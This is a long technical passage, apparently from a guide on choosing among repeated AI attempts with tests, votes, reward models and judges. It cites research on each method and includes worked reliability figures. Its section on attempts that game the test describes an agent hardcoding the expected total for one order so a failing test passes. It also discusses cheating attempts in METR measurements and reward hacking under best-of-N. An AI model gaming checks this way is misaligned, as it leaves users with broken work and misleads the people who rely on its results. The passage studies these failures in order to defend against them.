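The same effect appears when the routes are already very reliable. Melliar-Smith found that, to a first approximation, the number of alternates in a recovery block does not affect its rate of undetected errors, as long as there are at least two. Suppose each alternate is wrong once in 1,000 runs and the acceptance test misses one wrong result in ten. With two alternates, the block returns a wrong result about once in 10,000 runs and finds no acceptable result less than once in a million. Three more alternates would make it even rarer for the block to find no acceptable result, but it would return wrong results about as often as before, whereas a better test would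 reduce them.

This calculation assumes that the alternates and the test fail independently. Melliar-Smith also considered design errors that make every alternate and the test fail together. If such errors occur 5 times in 10,000, in addition to the ordinary errors, a single program without a test is wrong 15 times in 10,000 and the recovery block about 6 times, an improvement by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

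He expected these common errors to dominate in safety-critical software, because thorough validation removes most of the others before the software enters service. Validation is also likely to include most of the checks in the acceptance test, so the acceptance test may well miss a fault that validation missed. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not meet the reliability requirements of flight control.

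Coding agents raise the same difficulty. If every agent corrects its patch until the project's tests pass, running those tests again to select a patch will reject almost nothing. The tests helped the agents produce better patches, but the selector needs other evidence to tell the remaining wrong patches from the right ones.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The figures stay the same only for a fixed p and f. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, more attempts make accepted results less reliable on average. Easy tasks get an accepted result almost immediately, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted result is more likely to be wrong.

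Suppose an attempt is right with probability 0.5 on half of the tasks and 0.01 on the other half, and f is 0.05 on all of them. With one attempt per task, 87% of accepted results are right. This falls to 71% with up to ten attempts and approaches 56% with no limit. Raising the limit from one attempt to ten increases the share of tasks with a right result from about 26% to 51%, but the share with a wrong result grows proportionally faster, from about 4% to 21%.

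Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Suppose a right result is worth 1, a wrong one −4 and no result 0. The average value per task is then 0.106 with one attempt, 0.113 with two and 0.075 with three, and it is negative from five attempts on. With these values, the best limit is two attempts, even ignoring the computation used.

When attempts run in parallel, the number that pass is useful evidence. In this example, if five attempts out of ten pass, the task is almost certainly easy, and each accepted result is right with a probability of about 0.95. If only one passes, the task is probably hard, and that result is right with a probability of only about 0.18. A system that stops at the first pass doesn't collect this evidence. To use it, the builder must have measured p and f on a representative set of tasks. A rare right answer to a hard problem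 will also look suspicious.

### Repeated sampling on code and mathematics

AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that DeepMind presented in 2022, generated up to a million programs for a problem and ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement. This eliminated about 99% of the programs, but thousands could still remain, and the tests were too weak to identify a correct one among them. The system therefore grouped the remaining programs that behaved alike on further inputs and submitted at most ten.

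The experiments by Brown and colleagues, in which coverage kept growing with repeated attempts, show why a check is so valuable for hard problems. They drew 10,000 answers to each of a selection of mathematics problems, and on many of them only a small fraction were right. A vote will usually discard such rare answers, whereas a proof checker can accept a single valid proof among thousands of failures. Software tests fall between these two cases. Brown and colleagues warn that tests check a program's behaviour only on particular inputs, and can both accept wrong programs and reject right ones.

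*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures how much weak tests matter. Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough additional tests. They used the original tests to select programs, and counted an accepted program as right only if it also passed the additional tests. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task for most models, and 50 per MBPP task for every model.

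Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the additional ones. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. More attempts cannot make an accepted program more likely to be correct, so those models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however much computation they used.

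Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less real understanding of the tasks and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts a similar pattern without that assumption. If f is 0.05 for every model, accepted programs are right 99% of the time when p is 0.9 and 90% of the time when p is 0.3. The weaker model does worse only because more of the programs it submits to the check are wrong.

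They also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts on HumanEval for different penalties for a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try. As in the example above, most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, so later attempts produced a growing proportion of wrong programs. How quickly that proportion grew varied widely between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

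These models are now several generations old, and the tasks were much smaller than the jobs developers give current agents, so the particular limits should not guide a new system. Poor tests on a minority of tasks also caused much of the effect, which suggests that a builder can gain a lot by finding and improving the worst tests. But a stronger model still has a ceiling as long as it sometimes produces wrong results that the check accepts.

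### Tests that reject right results

So far the check has accepted every right result. If it rejects a right result with probability r, the formula becomes

P(right | accepted) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, rejecting half of the right results lowers the probability that an accepted result is right from 0.69 to 0.53. If the rejections are random, extra attempts can at least replace the lost right results. But a test often rejects right results for a fixed reason, such as a wrong expected value or a required function name that isn't in the task description. If the test rejects every right result on some task (r = 1), every accepted result is wrong, and extra attempts only make the system more likely to return a wrong result.

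Even prominent benchmarks contain such tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. The audit covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, because rejecting correct solutions makes frequent failure more likely. But even if all the others had sound tests, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

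OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that reproduces the original fix from its training data can meet a requirement that the task description leaves out, such as a particular error message. A selector that uses the flawed tests will then choose that fix over an equally good new one.

### Attempts that game the test

An attempt can also pass a test without doing the task. In the invoice repair, an agent might notice that the failing test uses order number 1047 and add a line that returns the expected total for that order. The test would then pass, but every other foreign customer would still get the wrong invoice.

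Selecting attempts that pass a test can make cheating much more common among the results than among the attempts. Suppose that 5% of attempts solve the problem, 2% game the test and the rest fail it. If the system keeps trying until an attempt passes, 29% of its results (2 out of 7) will come from gaming. On a harder task, where only 0.5% of attempts solve the problem and 2% still game the test, the figure rises to 80%. A builder who has watched a few runs and seen no cheating may therefore be surprised by how often the full system returns a result that cheats.

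Gaming also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that cheated, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

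### Making a check harder to fool

**Hidden tests** make it harder for an agent to write code for particular test cases. The agents work with one set of tests, and the selector uses another that the agents cannot read. The hidden tests should cover the same requirements with different inputs, such as other countries and order sizes. They lose their value if the system reports each hidden failure to the agents and lets them retry, because the agents can then adapt to the tests without seeing them.

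**A second check of a different kind** can greatly reduce how many wrong results pass. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong results and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of wrong results pass both. At p = 0.1, the probability that an accepted result is right rises from 0.69 to 0.98, and at p = 0.01 from 0.17 to 0.80. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, it adds nothing, so more tests written from the same misunderstanding of the tax rules would help little. A better second check might rerun last year's domestic orders and confirm that their totals have not changed, or compare some foreign invoices with totals an accountant worked out separately.

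The second check can also reject correct results. If each check independently rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 19%. That may be acceptable when other attempts are available, but the builder should examine some of the rejected results in case one of the checks is faulty.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that human-written tests are rarely available in real use, and that tests generated by a language model may reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones. If the same model writes both the patch and the tests, it may misread the requirement the same way both times, and the tests can then accept the incorrect patch.

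**Testing the tests** shows a builder roughly how often they go wrong. If a program known to be correct fails a test, the test is probably faulty. The share of programs with deliberate mistakes that pass is an estimate of f. If 5 out of 100 such programs pass, f is about 5% for mistakes of that kind. If none of the 100 pass, f could still be as high as 3%. Agents may make subtler mistakes than the planted ones, so wrong patches from earlier runs are better to use if the builder has them.

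**Reviewing the winning attempt** is often practical because there is only one to read, however many routes the system ran. The reviewer should look for changes to the tests, expected values copied from the tests into the code, and code that handles one particular case without an obvious reason. Untidy code may also be a warning sign, although neat code can still be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which passed only the weaker tests followed naming, commenting and length guidelines less closely than correct programs did.

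## Selecting by vote

Often no test suite or proof checker can judge a result. If three programs calculate the tax on an invoice and nobody knows the correct figure, the system can still compare the three figures. A vote treats agreement between routes as evidence that an answer is right. It needs a rule for counting votes and a way to decide which answers are the same.

### Majority, plurality and weights

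A *majority vote* returns an answer only if more than half of the routes give it. With three programs, two that agree outvote the third. If all three differ, there is no majority, and *A comparison of voting algorithms for n-version programming* (Gersting, Nist and colleagues, 1991) counts this as a failure of the whole group. A *plurality vote* returns the most common answer even if most routes gave something else. If five routes return tax totals of 20, 20, 15, 12 and 0, the plurality answer is 20, although only two routes returned it.

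A majority vote succeeds only if more than half of the routes are right. A plurality vote only needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one, but it may select an answer that few routes support. A system that can refuse to answer may therefore require a larger share of the votes.

Agreement between routes is stronger evidence when more answers are possible. Suppose three routes are each right 70% of the time, independently, and two of them agree against the third. On a yes-or-no question, the pair is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single route. If wrong answers are spread evenly across 100 values, the pair is right more than 99% of the time, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same value.

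A *weighted vote* gives more influence to routes with a better record. For yes-or-no questions and independent routes, the best weight for a route that is right with probability p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If one route is right 90% of the time and three others are each right 80% of the time, their weights are about 2.2 and 1.4, so the best route is outvoted only when all three others disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 94.4% of the time, compared with 92.0% for equal votes (breaking ties at random) and 90% for the best route alone. If the other routes are much weaker, the weighted vote may always follow the best one. For example, with one route at 90% and two at 60%, the two weaker routes can never outvote the first.

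On yes-or-no questions, the formula gives a negative weight to a route that is right only 40% of the time, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer. But if there are ten equally likely wrong answers, a route with the same accuracy gets a weight of about 1.9, as much as a route that is right 87% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Weights therefore have to come from measurements on similar tasks. The formula also gives too much influence to routes that tend to fail together, because it treats their agreement as independent evidence.

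### Deciding whether two answers are the same

Decimal numbers are harder to compare than multiple-choice letters. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately and round the results of calculations, so two correct programs can return slightly different numbers. A guide for software architects, arc42's *n version redundancy*, recommends that the voter treat numbers within a tolerance band as equal.

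Tolerance bands do not always produce clear groups. With a tolerance of 0.5, 10.0 matches 10.4 and 10.4 matches 10.8, but 10.0 does not match 10.8. For three numbers, the voter can avoid this problem by returning the median. If two of them are right apart from rounding, the median lies within the range of those two, whatever the third is.

Neither allowing a tolerance nor taking the median works when programs use a rounded number to make a decision. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) identified this difficulty in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Suppose a shop charges €5 postage for parcels of up to 0.6 kg and €9 for heavier ones, and an order contains items weighing 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kg. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a program that adds the weights from lightest to heaviest gets 0.6000000000000001 and charges €9, while one that adds them from heaviest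 to lightest gets 0.6 and charges €5. Both programs follow the specification. A tolerance wide enough to treat €5 and €9 as matching would also hide serious errors. If a third program wrongly charges €7, taking the median selects that wrong charge.

Adding a tolerance to the weight comparison only moves the threshold at which programs can disagree. If every program accepts parcels of up to 0.600001 kg at the lower rate, two programs can still calculate weights on opposite sides of that limit. Brilliant and colleagues show that consistency is impossible to guarantee when programs compare the results of finite-precision calculations. A vote can therefore end without a winner even though no program has failed. The programs can avoid this by agreeing on the weight before any of them compares it with the limit. But then they must all calculate the same intermediate number, which restricts how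 much their designs can differ.

Other tasks have more than one right answer. A route planner may find two equally short routes, and a programmer can usually fix a bug in several ways. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications correctly resulting in multiple solutions*, Pullum writes that having no way to handle such cases is one factor limiting the practical use of N-version programming.

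Language models can write the same answer in different ways, which splits its votes. Suppose ten attempts at a mathematics problem give "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice, "2" three times, and three other answers once each. A voter that compares the text selects "2" with three votes, while one that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal selects the right answer with four.

The software that extracts and compares answers can also make mistakes. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the original extraction program did not recognise superscript exponents, so it would read 3 × 10⁷ as 3. The error affected 16% of one model's numerical estimates, and the researchers had to extract all the estimates again. arc42 warns that a faulty comparison corrupts every decision and recommends keeping the voter simple.

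It is difficult to tell whether two answers match when they are text or code. A language model can judge whether two legal answers mean the same thing, but if it overlooks the word "not", it will count opposite answers as the same. Two programs may differ in every line and still behave identically, so a system has to group them by their outputs, as AlphaCode did. However, programs that agree on ten inputs may still differ on the eleventh.

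### Self-consistency

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced a voting method for language models called *self-consistency*. A model works through the same question several times, writing out its reasoning with some randomness, and the system returns the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without further training, this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and by 11.0 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems.

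Voting works well when mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, as slips in reasoning often do. It helps less when the model repeats the same mistake because it never learned a fact, such as the content of a Colombian statute. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for predicting which kind of error a task will produce. They also cite later research in which voting helped less as training made single attempts more accurate.

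### Thirty attempts with almost no gain

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested voting on a much larger scale in 2026, with 13 open models of between 3 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered the questions in five benchmarks, in groups of up to 30 separate attempts. The instructions were to give the final answer first and then a brief explanation, so most models had to answer before writing out any reasoning.

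| Benchmark | One attempt | Plurality vote of 30 | Coverage with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same kind of problem with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (difficult knowledge questions) | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

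On GSM8K, 30 attempts produced a right answer to a fifth more of the questions than one attempt did, but voting selected almost none of these additional right answers. The models usually gave one answer to each question more often than any other, and voting selected that answer, as the limit theorem for plurality voting predicts. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the observed frequency of each answer to predict the vote's accuracy at every team size. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and team size, the predictions were off by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Most of the predictions were tested on separate data, because the frequencies came from the teams of 30 and the smaller teams answered in separate runs.

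Two of the models reasoned before answering despite the instructions. Using 30 attempts instead of one raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the accuracy of the other eleven models changed by no more than a point. This fits the original results for self-consistency, which also relied on reasoning before the answer. But reasoning may not explain the whole gain. For one of the two models, the length limit cut off 44% of single attempts at MATH-500, and extra attempts could partly make up for unfinished ones. All 13 models are also small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how much a leading model would gain.

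Making the attempts more random barely helped the vote. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 on GSM-Hard increased the average number of different answers among 30 attempts from 3.3 to 13.0. Coverage rose from 13.5% to 22.8%, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 11.0%, because most of the added answers were wrong.

A vote among different models beat their average score but not the best model's score. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the best combination of five models on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Its members averaged 61.0%, and a vote among them scored 83.2%, but the strongest member scored 86.8% alone. Every model had an equal vote, so weighting votes by past accuracy might have closed some of the gap.

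Letting models revise their answers after seeing other attempts had a much larger effect. On GSM8K, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of teams of five from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was 26.5 points when each model read one other attempt and 26.6 when it read 29, so the number of attempts read hardly mattered. Much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. The experiment did not test this explanation by having models revise their work without seeing other answers.

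### Averaging estimates

A plurality vote is of little use for rough numerical estimates, because attempts may all give slightly different numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore averaged the answers to 529 *Fermi problems*, which ask for quantities such as how far the population of Australia would stretch if everyone joined hands. They used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, so an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

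For question k, let b be the model's average error on the logarithmic scale and σ² the variance of its separate attempts around that average. The mean squared error of N averaged attempts is then

MSE(N) = E[b²] + E[σ²] / N,

where E is the average over questions. More attempts shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. In the ten models used for this analysis, b² made up about 87% of the squared error, so even an unlimited number of attempts could remove only about 13%. Going from one attempt to five reduced the average absolute error (again on the logarithmic scale) by about 6%, and thirty attempts reduced it by only about 7%.

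The Australian example shows how such a bias can arise. Five attempts by one model all multiplied the population by a person's arm span, but four of them reported only about a tenth of the product their own working gave. Their answers averaged about 4.5 million metres, while the reference answer was 45.7 million. The fifth attempt first answered 25 million, then divided that by ten after seeing the others, although the instructions said that consensus was not the goal.

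Some of the reference answers were implausible. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 144 questions on which the typical model estimate and the reference differed by a factor of more than 1,000, the bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

Combining different models worked better here than on the right-or-wrong questions. Combining one estimate from each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave an average error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. If one model guesses too high and another too low, their average can be closer than either guess, whereas a vote cannot turn two different wrong answers into a right one.

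### A vote at every small step

Voting works much better on steps that a model nearly always gets right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes, and even one can spoil the solution.

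MAKER turns every move into a separate question. A model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, then starts the next step from that answer.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains w + k right votes and w wrong ones, for some number w. Swapping right and wrong gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The second sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the first. This ratio is the same for every w, so

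P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If steps fail independently, the probability of completing s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. For 1,048,575 steps and at least a 95% chance of no error, the smallest sufficient values of k are:

| Probability that one reply is right (p) | Lead required (k) | Chance of no error in the whole run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
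| 0.999 | 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 97.6% | 10.0 |

The required lead, k, grows slowly with the length of the task. At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the system can handle roughly 99 times as many steps with the same overall risk. But the steps need to stay small. If each reply had to contain 100 moves, only 37% of replies would be right throughout, and wrong ones could differ in many places, so the system would need many more replies to find enough that matched.

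For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed three or four votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong replies the researchers published for this step, the model misread which end of a list represented the top of a stack. It took disk 14 for the top disk, when disk 2 was on top, and moved disk 13 onto that stack.

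Two groups of wrong replies proposed this same move but gave different resulting positions, one with disk 13 at the beginning of the list and one with it at the end. MAKER counted them as different answers because it required both the move and the position to match exactly. This split the wrong vote and may have helped the right answer win.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The filters mainly reduced shared failures. Without them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

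A few unusually difficult steps can invalidate the calculation in the table. If p were 0.6 on just one step, a vote with k = 3 would get that step right only 77% of the time, so the whole run would succeed at most 77% of the time. If p were 0.4, that limit would fall to 23%, and a larger k would lower it further. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but a sample of that size can easily miss a problem that affects a handful of steps in a million.

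The puzzle was also unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry out one small step at a time. Each step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so answers could be compared by exact matching. The researchers could also calculate every correct move in advance and use those moves to measure p. A coding project rarely has all these properties, since deciding how to divide the work is part of the job and two good answers may look different.

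### Popular mistakes in code

Agreement can be especially misleading when several models write code. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, collected ten attempts from each of ten models, giving 100 candidate programs per problem. They assumed that 100 were too many to test, so a selection rule had to choose ten. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten passed.

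One rule chose the candidates most similar to all the others, as measured by CodeBLEU, which compares the text, structure and data flow of programs. This is a kind of vote, since a program scores higher when the others are more similar to it. Another rule selected for variety, starting with the candidates that had the highest and lowest similarity scores, then repeatedly adding the one that differed most from those already chosen. A simple baseline took the first attempt from each model.

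| Candidates tested | Defects4J (525 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most similar to the others | 25 | 69 | 103 |
| First attempt from each model | 97 | 123 | 169 |
| Ten chosen for variety | 164 | 127 | 160 |
| All ten from the best single model | 112 | 122 | 155 |
| All 100 (coverage) | 205 | 141 | 185 |

On Defects4J, which contains bugs from large open-source Java projects, choosing by similarity solved 25 problems, while the best single model solved 112. Models often produce similar programs that are wrong in the same way, and choosing by similarity favours these over rarer correct ones, a problem Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". Choosing for variety solved 164 problems, or 80% of those that had a passing candidate. The advantage was small on HumanEval-Java, and on LiveCodeBench the simple baseline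 did better.

The comparison exaggerates the weakness of an ordinary vote. Ten nearly identical programs tend to pass or fail together, so choosing the most similar ones wastes most of the ten tests. A vote based on how the programs behave might also do better than one based on how they are written. The variety rule makes it more likely that the shortlist of ten includes a good program, but the system still needs the tests to find it.

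### Signs that a vote is the wrong selector

A builder can predict how a vote will behave by storing about 30 attempts at each of a few hundred questions with known answers, then drawing smaller groups of those attempts at random. If coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct attempt) keeps rising as the groups get larger while the vote's accuracy stays flat or falls, more attempts are worthwhile only with a different selector.

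The stored answers also show how often the routes agree on a wrong answer. If 30 out of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, the routes share too many failures for agreement to be reliable evidence. The vote should also be correct more often than the best single route.

Another warning sign is that the winning answer usually gets only two or three votes out of 30. The voter may be counting equivalent answers as different. Reading a few dozen answers will show whether it is. If the answers really do differ and many are acceptable, as with essays or software designs, there is no particular reason to expect the most common one to be the best.

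A vote is also a poor choice when one route has better information than the others. Suppose four models answer from memory that the tax rate is 19%, and a fifth looks up the current table and finds 20%. An equal vote returns 19%. The system should instead check the table that the fifth model used.

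## Selecting by a learned score or a judging model

Suppose a customer disputes the tax on an invoice, and five routes each draft a reply. No test suite can check the letters, and voting won't work because no two will be the same. The system can still have another model choose the best letter or write a new one from all five. These selectors work on almost any task, but they make mistakes, some of which become more common as the number of attempts grows.

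### Scores, comparisons and synthesis

A *reward model* predicts which answer people would prefer. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people to mark the better one. They then train the model to give every answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If letter A scores one point more than letter B, the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a high score doesn't show that a letter is good, and the highest-scoring of sixteen letters may still be bad.

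In *best-of-N*, the system draws N attempts from a language model, scores each one and returns the attempt with the highest score.

A *judging model* is a general language model that reads answers along with written criteria, such as "states the correct rate" or "does not promise a refund". It can grade each answer separately or compare two at a time. Comparing every pair among 16 letters takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15. But the best letter has to win four rounds, and if the judge picks it 80% of the time in each round, it wins the tournament only 41% of the time. A judge may also favour whichever letter it reads first. The builder can run each comparison in both orders and ignore verdicts that change.

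In *synthesis*, a model reads all the results and writes a new one. If one letter has the right tax rate but the wrong total, and another has a sound calculation but the wrong rate, the new letter can combine the correct parts.

| Selector | Particular strength | Work for N results | Particular weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores thousands of results cheaply | N short evaluations | Needs preference data from similar tasks |
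| Judge comparing pairs | Weighs two results side by side and returns the winner unchanged | N − 1 to N(N − 1)/2 comparisons | Can favour results for their position or style |
| Synthesis | Can be right when every route is wrong | One call that reads all N results | Can spoil a right result |

Only synthesis can exceed coverage, because the other two selectors return one of the existing results.

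### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error.

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected score of 2.5 but an expected quality of only 1.25. The other half of its expected score comes from the scorer overrating it.

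*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. On average, the share of the winner's score that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the error had three times the variance of quality, the best of 16 would score 3.5 but have an expected quality of only 0.9, both measured in standard deviations of quality above the mean.

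| Attempts | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting with the flawed score takes 100 attempts to reach the quality that an error-free score would reach with 16. Improving the scorer may therefore help more than making many more attempts.

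*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. In the table, both the disappointment and the quality grow with N, but other kinds of error can make quality fall.

### Errors with heavy tails

Like the run times of search programs, scoring errors can have a heavy tail, with extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution. If errors are normally distributed, about one answer in 3.5 million is scored more than five standard deviations too high. With a heavy-tailed distribution of the same variance (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the rate is about one in 600. Among 1,000 answers, one or two will then probably be overrated by that much, while the best answer's quality is only about 3.2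 standard deviations above average, so the largest scoring error will often determine which answer is selected.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a limiting version of this result. If the score's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises.

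They also simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 attempts. In most cases, they set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error. With normal errors, the quality of the selected answer kept rising. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall after between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and in the sixth it peaked near the maximum number of attempts. With the most extreme error distribution, the selected answer was never significantly better than an average one.

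Some heavy tails are less harmful. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids severe collapse when the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The heavy-tailed errors in Kwa and colleagues' simulation all have tails that fall more slowly.

Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors were light-tailed too. Real errors also seem to depend on quality, contrary to an assumption in several of the proofs. For example, a scorer biased toward long answers may overrate most the answers that are worse because they ramble.

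### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the model's usual outputs. An answer's percentile, u, is the fraction of all the answers the model might give that score lower. A single attempt is equally likely to land at any percentile. The percentile of the best of N attempts has probability density N uᴺ⁻¹, because any of the N attempts can win and the other N − 1 must all score lower.

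The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-N,

KL = log N + (N − 1) × E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

since the average of log u for the winner is −1/N. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and 16 attempts give 1.84 nats. Answers at the very top of the score range become 16 times as likely, while an answer from the lower half wins only once in 65,536 times.

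*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. For instance, if the model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero for any N.

KL grows slowly, from 1.84 nats at 16 attempts to 5.91 nats at 1,000. It measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve.

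### Measurements of over-selection

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Human judgements of so many answers would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate this "gold" model, then selected answers with the smaller models and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

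The gold score at first rose with N and later fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. This pattern is called *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after experiments with up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because quality would then always rise with the score.

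By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and half that value of d gives three quarters of the maximum gain. If the peak is at N = 1,000 attempts, about 11 attempts are enough to get that much. Past the peak, the gain falls slowly as attempts are added and reaches zero only at about 50 billion, so a builder could run far too many attempts without seeing an obvious failure.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

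Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new formula also includes the amount of preference data, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Both studies measure quality with another reward model, so neither can detect flaws in the gold model.

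Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 attempts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected one with a reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Coverage cannot fall as attempts are added, so the selector caused the entire loss.

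*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a worst case it constructs, best-of-N falls short of the best achievable quality by at least about 0.17 × ε × √N, where N is the number of attempts and ε measures the reward model's typical error. Quadrupling the number of attempts doubles this bound, and halving the reward model's error would offset that increase.

### Remedies for over-selection

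The simplest remedy is to run fewer attempts, but the builder needs to know how many. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best number of attempts.

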